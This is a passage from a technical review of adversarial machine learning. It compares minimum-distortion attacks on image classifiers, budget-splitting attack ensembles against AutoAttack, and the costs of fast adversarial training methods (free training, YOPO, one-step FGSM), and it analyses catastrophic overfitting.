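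Cinà and colleagues also found errors, including programs that crash on certain inputs. A new attack reported to beat an older one may therefore have beaten only a poor implementation of it. Three people who worked on AttackBench have a conflict of interest, because Jérôme Rony also helped create DDN, and Maura Pintor and Battista Biggio also worked on FMN. However, the benchmark's code is public, and ALMA, another of Rony's attacks, did not reach the top five in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10.

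### What the leading attacks have in common

Nearly all the high-scoring attacks normalise the gradient, as DDN does, or apply a linear projection to it. Many also change their step length during the run, either on a fixed schedule such as DDN's cosine curve or when progress stalls. No attack that came first in its category uses a constant step length. Adam and momentum, which carry over information from earlier gradients, appear only occasionally.

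These patterns come from comparing finished attacks, so they do not isolate the effect of each feature. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues tested the features more directly by recombining the losses, optimisers, random starts and other components of well-known attacks into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They compared each attack with the best results of the whole pool, using a measure that included computing time. The benefit of a component depended on the dataset, the network's robustness, the norm and the other components in the attack. Normalised gradients and shrinking steps are therefore a sensible starting point, but a particular combination still needs testing on the networks in question.

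### Dividing one budget among several attacks

No attack in AttackBench scored 100, so the best attack must vary from image to image. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis and colleagues use this by dividing a single query budget among several minimum-distortion attacks and keeping the smallest change that any of them finds for each image.

Trying every possible division would take too long, so they use a greedy rule. It starts with no attacks and considers every permitted increase in one attack's allowance. For each increase it computes

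gain per query = (score after − score before) / (queries added)

The score is the average optimality over a set of training networks. The rule repeatedly makes the increase that improves the score most per query, until it has used up the query budget or no increase improves the score.

In the earlier example, suppose attack A needs 200 queries and attack B needs 100. B gains 78 points, or 0.78 per query, and A gains 94, or 0.47 per query, so the greedy rule picks B first. Adding A then raises the score to 100, because together the two attacks find all the pooled distances. The rule is quick but does not guarantee the best division of the budget. With only 200 queries in total, it would choose B, have too few left for A, and finish at 78, although A alone would have scored 94.

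Scionis and colleagues applied the rule to 17 defended networks and recorded the result at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger budget includes the smaller one, so a user can start with 4,000 queries and continue later without repeating work. A single attack run can use between 100 and 1,000 queries, in multiples of 100. The rule can also allocate queries to random restarts and to runs that target one of the nine most likely wrong classes.

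Much of the extra budget goes to random restarts, which account for 8,700 queries in the 12,000-query ℓ∞ group. Restarting a good attack from another point evidently often helped more than adding a different attack.

### Results against AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues tested the groups on 13 defences not used to build them, eight on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet, and compared the results with AutoAttack's. The table shows the number of defences on which their group did at least as well as AutoAttack.

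| Norm | Optimality, 4,000 queries | Optimality, 12,000 queries | Robust accuracy at the standard radius, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The advantage was clearest in ℓ2. On one ImageNet defence at the standard radius, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack, 16.8% under the group with 4,000 queries, and 15.5% under the group with 12,000.

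In ℓ∞, AutoAttack still had a higher optimality score than the 12,000-query group on one CIFAR-10 defence and two ImageNet defences. The gaps were tiny, with the largest at 99.55 against 99.37. At the standard ℓ∞ radius, AutoAttack left a lower robust accuracy on eight of the 13 defences, and its average lead over all 13 was 0.2 percentage points. It also used fewer queries. On one of the ImageNet defences, it lowered robust accuracy to 32.2% with 3,244 queries, while the group lowered it to 33.1% with 12,000.

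The two methods' query counts are difficult to compare because AutoAttack's queries give a result at one radius, while the group's cover every radius. The group is therefore more efficient for someone who wants the whole curve. For a single ℓ∞ result at the usual radius, AutoAttack is still the better choice on most of these defences.

The optimality comparison may also slightly favour the groups, because the best distances come from their own pool of attacks, which doesn't include AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues also had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between its points at ten radii. Where the true curve is below those lines, the estimate makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. This alone could explain small differences in ℓ∞ scores.

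Increasing the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries raised the average score on the 13 defences from 97.8 to 98.9 in ℓ1, from 98.8 to 99.6 in ℓ2 and from 99.3 to 99.6 in ℓ∞. The pool therefore reached most of its 12,000-query score with a third of the queries.

### Rankings of defences change with the radius

Scionis and colleagues also used the curves to check how much a ranking of defences depends on the radius. When they varied the radius in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two places.

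In one ℓ2 example, a defence trained with generated images had a robust accuracy of 71.1% at the standard radius of 0.5, while another, trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, had 58.9%. The second defence has higher robust accuracy at larger radii, and slightly more area under its accuracy curve over the whole range.

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index to rank defences without choosing a radius. For each image, they take the largest distance at which any of the defences still withstands the attack. The index is the area under a defence's curve divided by the area under the curve for these best distances. The two defences in the ℓ2 example have nearly equal scores, 59.5 and 60.4.

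Averaging over radii discards information that a user may need. If only changes below 0.5 are plausible in an application, the 12-point lead at that radius matters more than a tie on the index. The index also needs a separate calculation for each norm. The defence that ranked first on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞ came 16th of 20 in ℓ2.

An attack with fewer queries can still be enough for some comparisons, because more queries can only lower a defence's measured robustness. If a new defence already looks less robust after 4,000 queries than an existing one does after 12,000, the other 8,000 are unnecessary. If it looks more robust after 4,000, the longer attack is still needed.

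### What the pooled best can miss

The optimality score measures an attack only relative to the others in the pool. If every attack stops at the same unnecessarily distant point on the boundary, they all score 100. On the network with obfuscated gradients, for example, DeepFool and FAB each scored about 1, but in a pool of just those two, at least one would have scored 50 or more. A new attack that finds smaller changes also lowers the scores of the older ones.

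*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) ran a pool of six attacks plus random noise on about 2,300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, then used a solver to find the true minimum ℓ∞ distance. The pool's average distance was 4.1% too high on MNIST and 2.2% too high on CIFAR-10. Faster attack settings gave errors of 4.7% and 2.0%, so the extra computation made little difference.

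This is good evidence that a varied pool can come close to the true minimum, but it covers only small networks. The largest had about 80,000 parameters, compared with some 36 million for AttackBench's undefended CIFAR-10 network. Even so, the experiment took about 45,000 processor-core hours. The averages also leave out the 12% of MNIST examples and 16% of CIFAR-10 examples for which the solver failed to prove a minimum, and the attacks may have done worst on those.

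No comparable check exists for large networks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only white-box attacks that follow gradients, so it may overestimate the robustness of defences that obfuscate gradients. AutoAttack, by contrast, includes one attack that uses no gradients.

### From 2,000 queries to 20 steps

A training attack with 20 steps uses 40 queries, or 2% of AttackBench's limit. The leading attacks may not rank as high at that budget. With 1,000 steps, DDN ranked first in AttackBench for ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet, but with 20 steps and its default settings, it did far worse than boundary projection in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

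*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* used separate attack settings for budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 calls to the network. It found that DeepFool gave adequate results with very few calls, although other attacks were stronger overall. Similarly, DeepFool's original code needed only 28 passes in AttackBench.

Trust Region, another fast attack, appears in neither the top five nor the bottom five. It limits each step to the area where a local approximation of the network should be reliable. In the detailed ℓ∞ results from Cinà and colleagues, one version scored 84.9 on the undefended CIFAR-10 network with 10 forward and 14 backward passes, while the best attack scored 99.5 with 1,366 passes. On the network trained with augmented data, another version scored 91.4 with 65 passes. Trust Region was much less dependable in ℓ2, and on that same network it succeeded on fewer than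 40% of images.

AttackBench compares distortions, so it makes APGD search over ten radii. When training uses a fixed radius, one run is enough, and a high loss within that radius matters more than a small distortion.

A ranking of attacks for training would therefore need short runs, with settings chosen for that length, on networks that are still being trained. Scionis and colleagues already have part of the data, since they recorded each attack's distortion every 10 queries. However, their smallest query budget is 100, which allows 50 steps, more than is practical for most adversarial training.

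## Multi-step adversarial training and attempts to make it cheaper

Most researchers who train with PGD settle for seven to ten attack steps per weight update. This still takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tried to get the same robustness with less. Their reported speed-ups are very large, but more of the saving comes from shorter training schedules and smaller networks than from the attack itself.

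### How PGD became the standard training attack

Early adversarial training used FGSM, and the resulting networks were not robust to iterative attacks. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early ImageNet network that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained on FGSM examples. The network withstood one-step attacks, but an iterated version of FGSM broke it completely. Mądry and colleagues saw the same failure at large perturbation radii on smaller datasets. They explained that FGSM produces a very restricted set of examples, which the network can learn to handle without becoming robust to anything else.

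Mądry and colleagues defended PGD by showing that its final loss depends little on the random starting point. They ran it from 100,000 starts on each of several images and found no outliers in the final loss, although the runs ended at many different points. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find a much higher loss, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand the others too. In training, they used only one random start per image, because each image gets a new start on the next pass through the data.

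Their MNIST network, trained with 40-step attacks, classified 98.8% of unmodified test images correctly, 93.2% under a 40-step attack, and 89.3% under a 100-step attack with 20 restarts. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with 7-step attacks, classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly, 50.0% under a 7-step PGD attack, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. These were large improvements in 2017, since undefended networks classify almost no images correctly under the same attacks.

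Mądry and colleagues also found that robust training needs larger networks. When they trained small networks with PGD, some learned to predict the same class for every image, although ordinary training worked on the same networks. The attack therefore multiplies the training computation of a network that is already larger than usual. Their CIFAR-10 training took about four days on one graphics processor (GPU), according to Shafahi and colleagues.

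ImageNet required much more hardware. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first PGD training at that scale, which used 53 workers. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) then used 30 attack steps per update on 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs. Each run made 110 passes through about 1.28 million images, which took 38 hours (about 4,900 GPU-hours) for a ResNet-101 network and 52 hours (about 6,700 GPU-hours) for the larger ResNet-152.

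At a radius of 16/256, the ResNet-101 had a robust accuracy of 49.7% against a 10-step attack. The attack's target was one randomly chosen wrong class per image, which is easier to resist than an attack that succeeds with any wrong class. Xie and colleagues also added layers that smooth the network's internal features. With these layers, a ResNet-152 reached 55.7% against a 10-step attack and 42.6% against a 2,000-step attack.

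### Free training: one backward pass for two updates

In ordinary PGD training, the attack computes gradients with respect to the pixels, and the training step then computes gradients with respect to the weights. A single backward pass can produce both. Shafahi and colleagues use this in "free" training, which repeats the following on each batch of images:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the perturbed images, and keep the gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
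2. Update the weights to lower the loss.
3. Move the perturbation δ by ε along the sign of the pixel gradient to raise the loss, and clip it to the permitted radius.

One such update would be a weak attack, so free training repeats each batch m times before moving to the next one. It also divides the number of passes through the data by m, so it computes as many gradients in total as ordinary training. If ordinary training makes 200 passes and m = 8, free training makes 25 passes and repeats each batch eight times. This takes 200 gradient computations per image, compared with 1,600 for 200 passes of 7-step PGD training.

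The attack in free training is less precise than PGD. It computes the pixel gradient before the weights are updated, so the gradient is slightly out of date when the perturbation is next used. Each new batch also starts with the perturbations from the previous batch, which were computed for different images.

Despite this, free training did as well as PGD training on CIFAR-10. Free training with m = 8 took 785 minutes, about the same as ordinary training (780), while 7-step PGD training took 5,418. Against a 20-step PGD attack with ten restarts, robust accuracy was 46.3% for free training and 45.5% for PGD training. Robust accuracy depended heavily on the number of repeats. It was 33.4% with m = 2, 40.7% with m = 4 and 45.9% with m = 10, while accuracy on unmodified images fell steadily from 91.5% with m = 2 to 83.9% with m = 10.

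On ImageNet, free training of a ResNet-50 took about 50 hours on four P100 GPUs, or roughly 200 GPU-hours. With m = 4 and a radius of 2/255, robust accuracy was 43.4%. Xie and colleagues' run used far more compute, but the two are hard to compare because theirs involved larger networks, a radius eight times as large and a targeted attack.

Free training compares less favourably with 2-step PGD. When Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with each method at a radius of 4/255, 2-step PGD reached a robust accuracy of 36.3%, against 31.8% for free training, but took 3.5 times as long. Free training of a ResNet-152 reached 36.0% and was still faster than 2-step PGD on the ResNet-50. A larger network can therefore make up for free training's weaker attack, at least when training time is the main limit, though it is also slower to use after training.

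### YOPO: repeating only the first layer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, reduce the number of full passes in another way. A perturbation changes only the input, so it affects the rest of the network only through the output of the first layer. If f₀ is the first layer, the chain rule splits the pixel gradient into two factors:

∇L(x + δ) = p · ∂f₀(x + δ)/∂x

Here p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Computing p takes a full pass through the network, while the other factor needs only the first layer. YOPO computes p, holds it fixed, and updates the perturbation n times using the first layer alone. It does this m times, with a new p each time. Each full pass also yields a weight gradient, and YOPO sums these m gradients to update the weights once at the end.

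YOPO-5-3 therefore makes 15 attack updates with five full passes, while 10-step PGD training needs 11 full passes. Free training is essentially YOPO with n = 1, except that it updates the weights after every pass.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues justify the split with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from control theory. They treat the layers as successive time steps in a process controlled by the network's weights and the attacker's perturbation. The resulting conditions for an optimal solution link the perturbation directly only to the first layer's weights, but they do not guarantee that p stays accurate as the perturbation changes. The value of the extra updates also depends on the first layer. If that layer is purely linear, its derivative is constant, so with p fixed all n updates point in the same direction and amount to one step n times as long.

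On CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet, the reported times and robust accuracies against 20-step PGD were as follows:

| Training | Minutes | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 233 | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| 3-step PGD | 1,134 | 90.1% | 39.2% |
| 5-step PGD | 1,574 | 89.7% | 43.9% |
| 10-step PGD | 2,713 | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| Free, m = 8 | 667 | 86.3% | 47.0% |
| YOPO-3-5 | 299 | 87.3% | 43.0% |
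| YOPO-5-3 | 476 | 86.7% | 48.0% |

Training with YOPO-5-3 was 5.7 times as fast as with 10-step PGD and produced a slightly more robust model. The faster attack accounts for less than half of that speedup. Using five full passes through the network instead of 11 would make each epoch about 2.2 times as fast, so the remaining factor of about 2.6 probably comes mostly from training for fewer epochs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues expect YOPO to need fewer epochs because it uses every intermediate perturbation to train the weights, whereas PGD training uses only the final one.

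YOPO's small lead in robustness over free training disappeared when both used the same network and batch size. Shafahi and colleagues retrained their model with those settings and m = 10, and got 48.03%, compared with 47.98% for YOPO-5-3.

### Fast training: one step from a random start

Wong and colleagues asked why free training works when FGSM training does not, although both take full-sized sign steps. They suspected that the starting point was responsible. Free training starts from the previous perturbation, while plain FGSM starts from the unmodified image. Their method starts from a random point instead:

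δ = a random change with every coordinate between −ε and ε

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)), −ε, ε )

The network then trains on x + δ, so each update still takes two gradient computations, as in plain FGSM training.

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, training with FGSM started from the unmodified image gave 0% robust accuracy against 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42.4%, and a random start gave 44.0%. With the random start, raising the step size α from 8/255 to 10/255 increased robust accuracy to 46.1%, but α = 16/255 reduced it to 0%. This is an example of catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of robustness in one-step training.

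The main result is that this method trained a network to 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes, on a single consumer GPU. The same machine needed almost 83 hours for Mądry and colleagues' original code. Wong and colleagues also applied a short training schedule to the older methods, which makes it possible to separate the sources of the saving:

| Training | Epochs | Gradient computations per image | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
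|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-step PGD, original code | 205 | 1,640 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free (m = 8), original code | 205 | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| 7-step PGD, short schedule | 10 | 80 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free (m = 8), short schedule | 80 | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| FGSM from a random start, short schedule | 15 | 30 | 25 | 6.3 |

An epoch here is one pass through the data, except that in free training each repeat of a batch also counts, so its 80 epochs are ten passes with eight repeats each. The schedule raises the learning rate steadily from zero to a maximum and then lowers it, which lets the network learn in far fewer epochs.

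Training time fell from 4,966 minutes to 6.3, an almost 800-fold speed-up. PGD training became about 280 times as fast with the same number of attack steps. Fewer epochs account for a factor of about 20, and faster epochs for about 14. Each epoch was faster because of a smaller network, a ResNet-18 instead of a wide ResNet, and mixed-precision arithmetic, which does many calculations with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. Replacing seven attack steps with one made training only a further 2.8 times as fast, because each epoch was about four times as fast but the network needed 15 epochs instead of ten.

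The short schedule also removed free training's speed advantage over PGD training. Both took about 17.5 minutes, with 80 gradient computations per image. Free training had looked faster partly because PGD training had been run for 205 epochs, far more than it needed.

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues used FGSM training with mixed precision to train a ResNet-50 in 12.1 hours on four GPUs, with a robust accuracy of 43.4% at a radius of 2/255. Free training without mixed precision reached 43.3% in 52.2 hours. Mixed precision modestly reduced the time for both methods, from 14.6 to 12.1 hours for FGSM training and from 52.2 to 38.8 hours for free training.

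Most of the time saved on ImageNet came from training for fewer epochs. With 32-bit arithmetic, an average epoch took 58 minutes for FGSM training and 34 for free training, but FGSM training needed only 15 epochs, compared with 92 for free training. The attack still mattered indirectly, because free training lost accuracy when Wong and colleagues combined it with the other fast techniques.

### Is one step as good as seven?

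On the same short schedule, the one-step training of Wong and colleagues is nearly six times as fast as 7-step PGD training but produces a less robust model. Their best one-step result was 46.1% robust accuracy in 12 minutes, while PGD reached 50.7% in 69 minutes. Wong and colleagues conclude that one-step training is as effective as PGD training, which is true if the comparison is with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD, but it is fairer to compare the two methods on the same schedule.

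On MNIST, the two were closer. Robust accuracy at a radius of 0.3 was 88.8% after one-step training and 89.9% after 40-step PGD training. At a radius of 0.1, an exact solver proved robustness for 96.8% of images after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. The solver results rule out a weak test attack as the reason the one-step model appeared robust, at least for these very small networks.

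*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) compared all these methods on the same networks and hardware. It measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which is stronger than the PGD attacks used in the earlier comparisons. The results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are below.

| Training | ResNet-18 robust accuracy | Hours | Wide ResNet robust accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
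| 10-step PGD | 46.0% | 1.23 | 51.3% | 8.49 |
| Free | 36.0% | 0.33 | 41.2% | 2.31 |
| YOPO | 33.2% | 0.28 | 40.2% | 1.90 |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.0% | 0.22 | 0.0% | 1.67 |
| ATTA | 42.5% | 0.30 | 46.8% | 1.70 |
| ATAS | 45.4% | 0.30 | 48.7% | 1.63 |

ATTA stores the perturbation for every training image and continues from it the next time the image comes up, so a one-step attack gradually becomes a multi-step one. Huang and colleagues' method, ATAS, adds a separate step length for each image, with shorter steps where the gradient is large.

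Free training and YOPO were about ten points or more below 10-step PGD, although both had matched it in their original papers. The short schedule is the most likely reason. Free training took about 20 minutes on the ResNet-18, and Wong and colleagues had found that it gains less from a short schedule than PGD or FGSM training does. FGSM from a random start did well on the ResNet-18 but collapsed completely on the wide ResNet, so its speed is of little use without some protection against that failure.

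ATAS came within 0.6 points of PGD training on the ResNet-18 in a quarter of the time, and within 2.6 points on the wide ResNet in a fifth of the time. These figures may somewhat overstate how well ATAS compares with the other fast methods, since Huang and colleagues chose its settings themselves and ran the others with default step lengths. PGD training was too computationally demanding for them to run on ImageNet. Free training, YOPO and FGSM from a random start took 108 to 115 hours each to train a ResNet-50 there on two GPUs, and reached robust accuracies of 40.8%, 29.6% and 43.6%, respectively. ATAS reached 46.0% in 120 hours.

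### How many training steps are worth it

The number of attack steps has a clear effect on robustness, but the gain from each extra step shrinks quickly. These experiments varied it within one setup:

| Dataset and network | Source | Robust accuracy by number of training steps |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Wong and colleagues | 1 step: 46.1%; 7 steps: 50.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Huang and colleagues | 1 step: 43.0%; 10 steps: 46.0% |
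| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | 3 steps: 32.5%; 5 steps: 37.8%; 10 steps: 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | 3 steps: 39.2%; 5 steps: 43.9%; 10 steps: 47.0% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | Shafahi and colleagues | 2 steps: 17.1%; 7 steps: 22.8% |
| MNIST | Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | 5 steps: 42.4%; 10 steps: 77.0%; 40 steps: 96.6% |

Only figures within a row are comparable, because the test attacks and schedules differ.

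On the wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, going from three steps to five added 2.3 points of robust accuracy per step, while going from five to ten added 0.6 per step. In both ranges, each extra step added about 220 to 230 minutes of training, almost as long as a complete run of ordinary training. Each point of robust accuracy therefore took about 94 extra minutes between three and five steps, and about 357 between five and ten. If this trend continues, steps beyond the tenth would improve robust accuracy very little on CIFAR-10, but none of these experiments tested that.

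More steps also lower accuracy on unmodified images. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, this accuracy fell from 67.9% with two steps to 59.9% with seven.

MNIST appears to need many more steps, but the step length may explain much of this. Mądry and colleagues use steps of only 0.01, so a 5-step attack can move a pixel at most 0.05 from its starting point, although the permitted radius is 0.3. Wong and colleagues trained with a single step of 0.375 and got almost the same robustness as training with 40 short ones. The same problem could affect 3-step training on CIFAR-10, since three steps of 2/255 cannot cover a radius of 8/255. Attacks with fewer steps need longer ones, so comparing attacks at a fixed step length will exaggerate the value of extra steps.

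The training schedule can matter more than the attack. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues got 41.6% robust accuracy from a ResNet-18 with ten steps, while Wong and colleagues got 50.7% from the same kind of network with seven steps and a short schedule, against a stronger test attack. One reason may be robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls as training continues, even though the attack is unchanged. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this for a ResNet-18 trained with 10-step PGD, whose robust test accuracy peaked just after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, and then declined. Stopping such a model's training early saves computation and improves robustness.

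### Training attacks in 2026

Ten steps remain a common default in research. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* uses a 10-step attack for PGD training and for two popular variants, TRADES and MART. PGD training is still a standard baseline, for example in *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Researchers also still use the faster methods. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses free training for all its robust models, and *SORA* (2026), which proposes another fast method, includes free training with m = 8 and FGSM training among its baselines.

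Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, remove the attack from training altogether. Their method works with networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For a layer's values z, let v be the direction of the negative part, scaled to length 1. Applying the ReLU is then the same as subtracting the component of z along v:

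ReLU(z) = z − v(v·z)

For example, z = (3, −4) has v = (0, −1), and subtracting the component along v leaves (3, 0). The forward pass already provides v for every layer. Multiplying each layer's v back through the weight matrices of the earlier layers gives one direction in the space of input images per hidden layer. Johnson and Rim penalise the network for responding strongly to changes along these few directions, so training never needs a gradient with respect to the pixels.

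They first checked that adversarial changes use these directions. Removing the part of each change that lay along them cut the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.4%.

The penalty takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, slightly less than 3-step training. On MNIST, the resulting models matched 3-step PGD training for ℓ2 changes of up to 2% of the image's norm, and 40-step training up to 1.2%. PGD training was better beyond those limits, which are very small. A typical MNIST digit has an ℓ2 norm of about 9, so 2% is a distortion of roughly 0.2, whereas DDN needed 1.46 on average to fool an undefended MNIST network in tests by Rony and colleagues. A one-step attack from a random start is also faster than 2.8 steps. Until someone tests the method on larger images and radii, it is more interesting as evidence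 that training can do without pixel gradients than as a practical way to save computation.

The reuse of perturbations has spread beyond image classifiers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters into small components to find out which ones are necessary for each input. Training includes an attack that partly switches off the supposedly unnecessary components in the combination that most disrupts the output. The perturbations act on weights instead of pixels, but the attack still has to run throughout training, and keeping perturbations from one batch to the next spreads its computation over many updates.

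### The most robust models and their training compute

The highest robust accuracies come from much larger training runs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* listed a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* as first on CIFAR-10. The model, a very large WideResNet-94-16, has a robust accuracy of about 74% at a radius of 8/255, three points above the previous record. Mądry and colleagues' model had 45.8% at the same radius, against a weaker attack.

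The leaderboard may be missing newer work. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models on it for the ℓ∞ norm, and the most recent was from 2024.

The extra computation behind the improvement since 2017 went mainly into larger networks and large numbers of generated training images, not into longer training attacks. The opening section's arithmetic for the record model's training method assumes ten attack steps, only three more than Mądry and colleagues used. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* fits formulas for how robustness grows with network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. With settings chosen using these formulas, training matched the previous record with 20% less computation. With the same computation as that record, a network a third of the size gained one point. The full three-point gain needed more computation.

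The same formulas suggest that further gains will take an enormous amount of computation. People classify about 90% of the attacked images correctly, and the rest have mostly changed so much that the original label no longer fits. Matching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 GPUs. An estimate so far beyond the measured range is very uncertain, but a faster attack would barely change it. Removing all ten attack steps would cut the computation by a factor of less than four, based on the operation count for the record model's method.

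## Why training with a one-step attack can suddenly fail

FGSM training sometimes produced robust accuracies of 0% in the comparisons above because of a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The collapse can come after many epochs of successful training, and it takes only a few hundred weight updates. The training loss doesn't reveal the collapse, because the network still resists the one-step attack it trains on. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, several remedies that need little extra compute now work most of the time. Researchers still disagree about what starts the collapse.

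### One collapse, batch by batch

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) trained a PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 13, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images. The accuracy gap opened between a weak attack and a strong one, rather than between training and test images as in ordinary overfitting.

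To see the change more closely, they resumed training from the network saved at epoch 12 for four more epochs of 196 batches each, measuring it batch by batch. For the first 140 batches, the network was robust, and longer FGSM steps did more damage than shorter ones. Between batches 140 and 392, accuracy under PGD dropped to zero. DeepFool found shorter and shorter perturbations but needed more iterations to find them, which suggests that the decision boundary was moving closer and becoming more curved. FGSM steps of every length became less effective, so the FGSM direction no longer led to the boundary.

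After batch 392, the gradients grew quickly and short FGSM steps became harmful again. A step of about 20% of the full length lowered accuracy the most, and accuracy rose again as the step got longer. The network now misclassified images in a region between the original image and the full-length FGSM example. *SORA* describes the same pattern in another collapsed network, where FGSM was very effective with a step of 2/255 but not with one of 6/255.

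### Why training does not correct the weakness

As long as the loss is roughly linear within the allowed radius, FGSM ends near the most damaging point, and lowering the loss there makes the network more robust. But a weight update can also bend the loss surface so that the loss falls only at the FGSM point. The gradient at the original image then no longer leads to the most damaging changes, and the FGSM example becomes easy to classify. Training never includes the damaging points, so the network isn't penalised for misclassifying them.

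A simple formula can show the effect. Let t be the fraction of the full FGSM step, and m(t) the margin by which the correct class leads, which is negative when the network is wrong. In a healthy network, the margin might be

m(t) = 1 − 0.8t

The full step reduces it to 0.2, and training works to raise it. After a collapse, it might be

m(t) = 1 − 10t + 10t²

The margin still falls at first, so FGSM steps in the same direction. Steps between 11% and 89% of the full length all cause an error, but at t = 1 the margin is back to 1, the same as for the original image. Training only at t = 1 would not reveal these errors.

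Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured this bending with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

cos( ∇L(x, y), ∇L(x + η, y) )

Here η is a random change within the allowed radius, and the result is averaged over images. Alignment equals 1 if the loss is linear within the radius, and is near 0 if the gradients at the two points are unrelated. In their run, the collapse came around epoch 23, and alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM was almost as strong an attack as PGD.

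These curves show only that the changes coincide, but an experiment on a network with four filters gives more direct evidence. When this network collapsed, one filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find a filter responsible for the collapse in deep networks, but they found that an untrained ResNet-18 has an alignment of 0.85, which helps explain why FGSM training works at first.

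*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines why the network does not recover. Every 100 batches, Pan saved the current weights and a running average of recent weights, then tested points on the straight line from the average to the current weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along these lines, but after the collapse, moving from the average to the current weights destroyed 69–77% of the robust accuracy. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to bring the weights back.

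Pan concludes that random noise in training makes the weights drift in such directions. The measurements are better evidence that the path is flat than that the drift is random. The mathematical argument is informal, and Pan acknowledges that the drift has a consistent bias in plain FGSM training.

### Label leaking and gradient masking

FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. In label leaking, the network learns to use this information instead of becoming robust. A typical sign is higher accuracy on FGSM examples than on unmodified images, which *SORA* reports for some collapsed networks. LIET, a one-step method that removes label information during training, is among the most robust fast methods. This fits the idea that leaked labels contribute to the collapse, but it does not isolate their effect.

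Under gradient masking, a network's gradients no longer lead to damaging changes, even though such changes still exist. Gradient masking can also defeat short iterative attacks. In one of Pan's collapsed networks, accuracy under three-step PGD with a step size of 2/255 rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD broke the network. Someone who monitors training with only two or three attack steps could therefore miss the collapse.

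### What starts the collapse?

In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) attribute the sudden failure to very small gradient elements. FGSM uses only the sign of each element, so a small weight update that flips the sign of a tiny element can move the corresponding pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. Robust networks tend to have many gradient elements near zero, which would explain why the problem appears late in training.

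In their experiments, the weights and the FGSM perturbations both changed sharply in the epoch of the collapse. Setting the smallest 35% of gradient elements to zero prevented the jump in the perturbations and the collapse. But it also leaves the affected pixels at their random starting values, which makes the average perturbation about 12% shorter, and shorter perturbations can prevent collapse by themselves.

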